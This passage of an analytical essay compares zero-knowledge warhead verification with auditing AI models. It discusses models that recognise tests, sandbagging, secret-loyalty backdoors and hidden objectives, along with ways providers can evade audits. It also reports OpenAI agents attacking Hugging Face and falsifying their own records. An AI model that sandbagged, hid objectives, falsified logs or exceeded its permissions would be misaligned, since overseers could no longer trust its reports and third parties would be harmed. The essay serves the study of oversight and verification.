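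Glaser and colleagues simulated a test in which a host had replaced tungsten rings with lead ones. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of genuine objects would fail. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best statistical test missed the fake less than 1% of the time.

A host that prepares one preload for the real warhead and one for a fake has a 50% chance of escaping detection each round, which falls to about 3% after five rounds. Inspecting several warheads at once also makes cheating harder. If the host presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference, with a matching preload for each, the inspector pairs them all correctly by luck one time in ten. If a wrong pairing goes unnoticed at most 10% of the time, the host's probability of escaping detection is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

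### The experiments

That last calculation comes from *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016), which describes the first physical test. The researchers used patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood as stand-ins for warheads. They put seven bubble detectors behind each pattern, preloaded them to match the reference, and added up ten exposures, which should have brought every detector to 1,191 bubbles.

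The match score was the sum of the seven detectors' squared deviations from that number, each divided by its expected variance. A genuine object should score about 7, because each detector adds about 1 on average.

| Object inspected | Score | Chance that a genuine object would score as high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern swapped left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
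| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | 133 and 88 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last fake would fail if the two sides had agreed to reject 5% of genuine objects, but pass if they had agreed to reject 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommend repeating the test to detect differences this small. They tested only one orientation and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

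The energy matters because the fast neutrons in this experiment barely distinguish uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, from the far more common uranium-238. Other researchers have used slower neutrons, which particular isotopes absorb at particular energies. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the host hides the measurement by placing a filter of unknown composition in the beam with the object, so the inspector sees only their combined effect. In May 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* reported telling a depleted-uranium fake from highly enriched uranium. The experimenters used analogue circuits, partly because nobody can yet inspect every feature of a digital chip. They had no plutonium to test.

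### The first genuine warhead

A perfect match shows only that two objects are alike. A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, pointed out that if every object were an empty container, they would all match (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). The panel saw no way to avoid needing a reference warhead that both sides already trust, and inspectors would have to keep watch over it for as long as they used it.

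A reference warhead taken from a deployed missile is more likely to be real, since a country that relies on its missiles has good reason to arm them properly, but the country could still have planted a fake there. Marleau and colleagues suggest choosing several warheads at random from a large missile field and comparing them with one another. If inspectors chose five, a country would need fakes on about 87% of its missiles to have even a 50% chance that all five were fake, which would leave most of its missiles without real warheads.

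### When the result is a mismatch

A red light could mean that the warhead is fake, the detector is faulty, or the container is a few millimetres out of place. If 5% of genuine warheads fail by chance, inspecting 100 of them will produce about five false alarms. Repeating the test would clear most of these, but wouldn't help if the container were misplaced the same way each time.

With an information barrier, the inspector can't investigate any further. With preloaded detectors, the inspector can learn too much, because a mismatch reveals part of the secret. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the entire preload. Even the usual test of an instrument, showing that it rejects a known fake, would leak information. Marleau and colleagues also warn that tiny alignment errors, each invisible in a single test, could add up to a picture over many inspections.

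One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector can't tell where a discrepancy came from. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) describes another, which uses undeveloped film as a commitment. Someone photographs the detectors without looking at them, and the host then checks them in private. If nothing has gone wrong, the host releases the detectors, and the inspector compares them with the developed film. A refusal to release them would presumably have to count as a failure, as would a missing result in a software audit.

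Marleau later worked on a system that needs no secret preload, which Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) tested on matching and non-matching objects in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*. Two objects sit on opposite sides of a detector, behind a moving mask that is open on one side wherever it is closed on the other. If the objects are identical, the detector's count stays constant as the mask moves.

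Even a sound result may not persuade everyone who matters. A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who took part, since anyone could have made up the record of it. Marleau and colleagues note that arms control needs proof that convinces outsiders too, because both governments will want to convince other countries that they didn't stage the inspection. An American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily events could disrupt even the participants' confidence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

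### How an AI model differs from a warhead

Matching is much easier for AI models than for warheads, because an overseer can compare fingerprints of the weights. But a match shows only that a company is deploying the model that somebody examined earlier. For a warhead, "genuine" has a settled meaning, and the hard part is finding a genuine example. Nobody has a complete list of the properties that make a model dangerous, so there is no certified safe model to use as the reference.

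The host of a warhead inspection also knows the answer before the inspector arrives. It can preload the detectors correctly only because it knows the full design. A developer has every number in its model but may still not know what the model can do. The developer has to find out by testing, and the model might behave differently if it recognises the test. The designers of the Trilateral instrument could prevent that kind of deception in the detector by giving it no information about which mode it was in. The plutonium needed no such safeguard, because it gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it.

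## What it costs to establish one yes-or-no fact about a model

Suppose the overseer asks, "Does the model help the attacker in fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests?" The developer has to send the model requests and count how often it helps the attacker, so one yes-or-no answer may require thousands of replies. With a fixed list of a hundred tasks, 41 unsolved tasks were enough to certify that the model was below the limit. But nobody can list every request that people might make, so here testing can give only a degree of confidence.

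### How many clean trials are enough

Let p be the model's failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The overseer wants a model that fails at rate p or higher to pass by luck with a probability of at most δ. It therefore needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that means 2,995 clean trials. Showing with the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. (For small p, the number is close to 3/p.)

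The 95% means that an unsafe model would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a model that passes is 95% likely to be safe. That probability also depends on how many of the models submitted are unsafe. The test can also reject safe models. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. If the overseer allows one failure, the test needs about 4,700 trials, but the chance of wrongly rejecting this model drops to about 8%.

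This assumes that the marker notices every failure. If marking software misses half of them, the overseer needs twice as many trials. The trials must also be independent, so a hundred rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

Most importantly, the test requests must resemble the requests the model will get in use. Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) trained models to encourage violence by extremists when the violence would benefit one particular politician. The three main models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations and almost never in other conversations. Auditors who didn't know which politician the models favoured tried five standard questioning techniques and never exposed the loyalty. Each technique produced just 30 replies per model, and 30 clean trials show only that a rate is below about 10%. But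 a much larger sample would not have helped much if the questions still didn't resemble the conversations that trigger the behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the test requests and behaves perfectly on those. Its failure rate in the test is then (1 − r)p, and the overseer needs about 3/((1 − r)p) clean trials. If r is 90%, that is 30,000 trials instead of 3,000, and if r is 100%, no number of trials is enough. The overseer doesn't know r, so they can't calculate how many trials they need.

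Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance, though even the best was far from reliable. A model may also represent the difference internally without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of any of the six models studied.

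It is less clear whether models act on this. Sheshadri and others compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they appeared to be observed and when they didn't. The gap exceeded 1% in only five models, according to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026). That is reassuring about average behaviour, but it doesn't show that a model meets a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, because a gap of just under 1% could hide almost ten times as many failures as the limit allows.

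*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

When an audit tests whether a model stays below a capability limit, the model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on some tests, and another team tried to find those two. After 160 person-hours, the second team classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission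 to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

Yet training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it doesn't reliably identify sandbagging. An overseer enforcing a capability limit doesn't need to identify sandbagging, because it can train every model briefly before the test and check only whether the resulting score is below 60. Taylor and colleagues caution that performance may be harder to restore in models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to. One team had trained these two to underperform unless a prompt contained a password.

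### Trading access for data and computing power

An overseer that doubts a model's answers could ask more questions or ask to see inside the model. Goyal and colleagues measured how much each helps. They trained a *probe*, a small neural network that does the auditor's job, for three audit tasks. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries, and the probe's size, which stood for computing power. Access began with the model's output and extended back through its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation.

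| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe must find | The difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | Whether a model's reply is a lie |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
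| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

Access to the hidden layers helped little in estimating the fairness gap. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs.

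How well the probes detected manipulated answers depended on what they could see of the model. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that a probe would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, that chance stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the probe had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing, and queries beyond about the first 100 helped little.

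In a minimal audit, the overseer sees only a yes or a no, and can't tell from that alone whether the model produced it in response to the question. A cryptographic proof that a committed model produced the answer from that input would show this without revealing any hidden layers.

For detecting lies, access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With the text alone, the best scores ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. More data often made them slightly worse at those other kinds.

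Goyal and colleagues say that an "exchange rate" exists between the three resources, meaning that different combinations can give an audit of the same quality. An auditor refused one resource may therefore be able to compensate with more of another. In lie detection, 100 conversations with one hidden layer gave a score of 0.92. Without hidden layers, 3,000 conversations gave 0.90, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing access.

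I would be wary of writing such a rate into a contract. It varied between the four language models, and for manipulated answers no number of queries could replace access. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data. The quality curves also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which an auditor with one attempt shouldn't expect to match. But a better method than these probes might need less access. Researchers can work out the rate only if they have full access to comparable models and the correct answers.

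### Searching for a planted objective

In these tasks, the auditor knows what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an *auditing game* in which the auditors did not. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the software that scores replies during training, and to conceal this. The model had picked up odd habits that this software supposedly rewarded, such as putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the one limited to ordinary queries did not. Because only one team had such limited access, we can't separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

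Researchers have since repeated the exercise in other forms. AI agents found the same objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings, according to Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were both key to success. (Anthropic had also developed the agents on this game, so the figures may be flattering.)

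Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. Simple questioning techniques almost never exposed its objective after it was trained to resist them. However, the researchers found a feature inside the model that became active whenever it exploited one of the flaws. They did not run a new contest, so nobody knows whether this feature would have led a team to the objective.

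A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours and compared 13 sets of tools. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals did as well, and one reduced the success rate to 22%. The best tools didn't need access to the weights, but they needed more control over the model's input than a chat window gives.

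None of the 13 sets included a search of the training data, which may explain part of the difference from the original game. Training data also helped with the secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples of 100 training conversations. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven that the monitor rated most worrying were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three rated most worrying was. These numbers are very small, but one such conversation would be enough to start an investigation. This is a problem for a minimal audit, because training data is among the things a developer most wants to keep secret.

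Queries alone can be enough to establish a fact about a simple model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that use 25 facts about a stroke patient to predict how the patient will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Letting it see the weights of two unflawed networks barely improved its description of them. But an auditor can't systematically vary everything people might type to a chatbot, as it can with 25 inputs.

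### Hiding the auditor's questions

A developer that sees the questions in advance can prepare for them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements. The company then ran the same searches itself and deleted the scams it found, which made the library look clean without any general screening of advertisers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite this case and propose an audit in which the provider never learns which of its answers count:

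1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random subset and retrieves those answers.
4. It calculates the result, such as a fairness gap, and compares it with the limit.

The third step uses *private information retrieval*. Suppose the provider holds four answers, 7, 2, 9 and 4, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0 with each number encrypted, so the provider can't tell which is the 1. Homomorphic encryption lets the provider multiply each answer by the matching number and add up the results, 0 + 0 + 9 + 0, without decrypting anything. The provider returns the encrypted total, and the auditor decrypts it to get 9.

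After some preparation, retrieving an answer takes about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte table and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gigabytes. For a language model, answering all the candidate questions that the auditor never looks at would take more work than the retrieval.

Godinot and colleagues write that the auditor learns only the answers it picks, but this claim seems too strong for the version of the protocol they use. That version arranges the answers in a grid and returns an encrypted column, so a curious auditor with the key could decrypt the whole column. A minimal audit would need a version that protects both sides.

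Hiding the questions doesn't stop a provider from falsifying answers before it commits to them. To catch this, the auditor mixes in k check questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the provider's public service. If the provider changes m of n answers, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ,

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check question. Without hidden questions, very few changes may be enough. With 400 questions divided equally between two groups, a provider can reduce its apparent fairness gap by 0.01 by changing just two answers.

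In seven experiments, Godinot and colleagues calculated that hiding the questions roughly doubled the chance of catching a provider that needed to conceal half its gap, unless that chance was already high. In the best case, with data on criminal defendants and 50 check questions, the chance rose from 68% to 90%. But their theorem gives a number of changes sufficient to pass with high probability, which may be more than a provider needs. By their own figures, the provider could not reach that number in any of the seven experiments, so they assumed it would erase its entire gap. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could erase only half, and the auditor would catch it 68% of the time, the same as without hidden questions. The real gain from hiding the questions is that the provider can no longer be sure of passing by correcting only the answers that count.

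That gain mostly disappears when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous replies to 30 of 30,000 candidate questions. The developer can replace all 30 replies before it commits, and with q at 80%, 50 check questions would catch the replacements only about 4% of the time. The overseer would need a proof or sealed hardware to show that the replies came from the model. Sealed hardware could also keep the questions hidden until the developer had committed to the weights.

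### What the auditor must process and what it must learn

The overseer doesn't have to read the replies a test processes, even though there may have to be thousands of them. An enclave could run 2,995 trials, mark them and release one bit. If each reply had 1,000 tokens, the slow prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built would take about 19 days and cost about $170. Newer hardware would be much faster. This works if people can agree beforehand on the questions and the marking, and if software can do the marking reliably. A fairness gap and a score on a fixed set of tasks after a little training both meet these conditions.

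An open-ended search is harder to run inside a sealed enclave. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which sabotaged the company's work but had not learned to hide it. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who then had two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's overall report had flagged only one of the saboteurs, because it overlooked the evidence against the other two among thousands of conversations. If an enclave had released only the agent's verdict, two saboteurs would have passed.

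A sealed search could also lead an overseer to refuse too many models. In Liu and Yang's experiment, GPT-6 Astra reported many problems besides the planted flaws, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check. An overseer that asked only "Did the auditor report a problem?" would therefore get a yes for many sound models. The program could also check reports inside the enclave, which would remove many false alarms before anyone outside saw them.

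For failures that software can't yet judge, a person will have to see some of the evidence. The enclave could release only the few conversations that score highest for suspicious behaviour, where Treutlein and colleagues found most of the signs of sabotage. The developer would then disclose more than one bit, but far less than the full record of the test.

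## What auditors of AI companies asked and were shown in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, outside auditors examined several leading AI companies without using short lists of yes-or-no questions. They usually saw a great deal of information, and the companies then had a say in how much of it was made public. The best-documented cases come from METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Its reports describe what the companies provided and withheld, so we can ask whether METR could have reached the same conclusions with less information.

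### Four companies questioned separately

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents working inside a company could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the problem into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards).

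Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the company decide which of its non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

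If this conclusion is about the four companies together, METR needed evidence from only one company to show that a small rogue deployment could happen somewhere, but it needed answers from all four to rule out a highly robust one.

METR didn't need some of its other evidence. A rogue deployment requires means, motive and opportunity, and METR ruled out the highly robust kind because the agents lacked the means. It didn't need to know their motives for that half of the conclusion. But it could hardly have known beforehand which of the three would be missing. It also expects rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and once the agents have the means, the verdict will depend on motive and opportunity.

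The public learned something like the answer to a pooled question. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. This protected the companies from METR's readers but not from METR, which knew where every fact came from. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must show the assessor, which suggests that the four companies largely decided this for themselves.

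METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish, which it calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. But it mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, explaining that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

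The most worrying term allowed a company to leave silently, for any reason, before it had approved the release of any non-public information. The four named companies evidently stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began and withdrew. Suppose five companies start, each has an independent 20% chance of a bad private report, and any company with a bad report leaves. At least one would leave 67% of the time, but readers would see only good results. The argument that silence should arouse suspicion works only if people know which companies are silent. An auditor could easily fix this by publishing the list of participants before starting work.

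### Seven questions and six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a narrower investigation of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. These covered the sequence of events, how the agents collaborated, why they joined an attack they recognised as outside their tasks, and how they tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

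The original plan allowed two days at the end of July 2026. In their first private report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

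They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each of one agent's actions and reasoning. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had about eight minutes per transcript, even if they had read nothing else. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. They also could not assume the transcripts were accurate, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those evaluated.

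On the third visit, the investigators corrected at least one misreading. They had taken a recurring term on the agents' message board for a phase of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would have misunderstood one of the main organisers.

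OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It also excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out.

The public saw even less. OpenAI had agreed to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

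They also printed a *redaction summary statement* at the top, which says whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text doesn't mention. Here the answer was no. This is a minimal disclosure in its own right, since readers learn one fact about the hidden material and nothing else. Its value depends on trusting METR, which admits that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its judgment while drafting and negotiating redactions. (METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.)

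Politicians objected to the terms. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. According to METR, the scope was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later, which probably explains the difference. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access, and that they had not seen all the models' output.

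It's hard to say whether the investigators could have managed with less, because nobody had linked the seven questions to a decision. If the decision had been whether to suspend this kind of experiment, one message from the board and one transcript of an agent attacking Hugging Face would have been a sufficient certificate. Whether to resume the experiments would depend on OpenAI's fixes, which were out of scope, so the investigators saw little of the evidence needed for that decision, along with tens of thousands of unnecessary items.

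### Checking a company's own argument

Anthropic instead writes a report arguing that a risk is low, and METR, an outside reviewer, checks the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own against its developers' intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as the model planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

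METR began with something close to a minimal audit. It sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, which asked the company to confirm the assumptions that METR expected its own judgment to rest on. It then read the answers alongside Anthropic's documents and asked for more detail about five matters:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic had done about it
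- how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective computing power from one model to the next
- how much pressure training could have put on the chain of thought, which might make it a less reliable guide to what the model was doing
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

Only the last of these is naturally a yes-or-no question. An auditor could have put that question on a checklist for any company, but would be unlikely to have thought of asking about the persona without first learning that it existed.

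METR saw the full, unredacted report, an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. It also interviewed key employees. METR thought there were few gaps where a little more information could have significantly changed its opinion.

Anthropic didn't let METR publish the checklist answers. It also removed from the public report technical details about how it filtered data and trained models, how its models differed, and how its internal research was going. METR found these redactions reasonable after considering their scope, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It also confirmed that the public version marked each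 redaction where it occurred.

The only redactions METR considered material concerned the computing power used to train Opus 4 and the differences between particular models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a statement that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power. The public therefore knows that an outsider has considered the estimate, but doesn't know what it is.

METR's system for grading its objections comes close to identifying which facts are pivotal. It calls an issue critical if it would probably change the report's main conclusion, significant if it leaves real doubt about a claim without affecting that conclusion, and minor if it is very unlikely to matter. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After both sides made revisions, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained, and no critical ones. Several significant issues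 could still change a conclusion together, even if none would alone.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Reaching that conclusion required evidence on all nine pathways, because a single dangerous pathway would have overturned it. Some of the evidence within each pathway was probably unnecessary. METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. A company that identified all of its critical evidence would have most of the questions for a minimal audit.

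### When the conclusion is right but the evidence is poor

METR continued these reviews in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again received an unredacted sabotage report and other materials, and it reviewed two versions of the report. It then assessed a different claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the claim but not with the argument for it, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

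METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This supports the idea of a minimal audit, since METR could reach the right verdict largely without the company's internal evidence. But some of the evidence that persuaded METR came from watching a model already in use, and an overseer deciding whether to release a model would not have such evidence.

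An overseer who asked only "Is the risk very low?" would have received a correct yes without learning that the survey was weak. If Anthropic used the same survey to judge a more capable model, the next yes might be wrong. Anthropic also did not publish some of this evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public tests, internal monitoring and the survey, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

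METR also examined the pace of research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The most useful evidence on this subject may also be the most sensitive, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help anyone trying to do the same. A yes-or-no answer to "Has the pace at least doubled?" would protect that information. But if an auditor's estimate were close to double, a small error could change the answer, and readers would then have the most reason to want the evidence behind it.

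### Who controls the report

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company, should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reported that, in response, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cutting material from reports to protect confidential information.

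The companies also worried that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Neither measure reduces what the evaluators see. The first could make audits worse, because a company that learns its auditors' methods can prepare for the next visit. Position papers on audits usually focus on the developer's secrets, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, and considers cryptography and secure hardware as ways to provide it.

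Redaction is easiest to defend when an audit finds security vulnerabilities, because publishing a working method for getting past a monitor would help attackers, and perhaps future models trained on it. A redacted report could still give the number of vulnerabilities, their severity and whether the company had fixed them. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published a redacted report on OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026.

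Trade secrets are a harder case. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. When the two overlap, a company that controls the redactions can weaken the evidence for an unwelcome finding without changing the finding. A neutral third party could decide disputed redactions, but in the cases so far the company and the auditor have settled them between themselves.

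### Apollo Research and one part of one model

By December, the argument had moved from what evaluators could publish to what they were allowed to see. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to *subvert* their developers, meaning to undermine the methods used to align or control the models or their successors. Apollo had much less access when it tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September. It had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's chain of thought on only two of them.

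Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, then complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the work as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo, judging the access too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

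Outsiders can't easily settle who is right, because the dispute is partly about what "initial" access meant. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so it knew it was accepting a compromise. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that.

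Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to EconoTimes, Transluce said its pilot didn't include employee-level access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the pilots were happening, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to hold them. But he pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

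OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may remove confidential information from the final report, but readers should still learn how much Apollo saw. These terms make it hard for a company to hide that it refused access, whereas a participant in METR's pilot could leave silently.

A company could cite the idea of a minimal audit to defend a narrow scope, but the theory only justifies withholding facts that could not change the decision. If OpenAI withheld records that could have shown a model trying to subvert its developers, it would be withholding facts the decision depends on. For example, if a model misbehaved in one of the ten parts of a training run, an evaluator who sees one part at random has a 10% chance of seeing the misbehavior. If the company chooses the part, the chance may be zero.

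### The case for fixing the questions in advance

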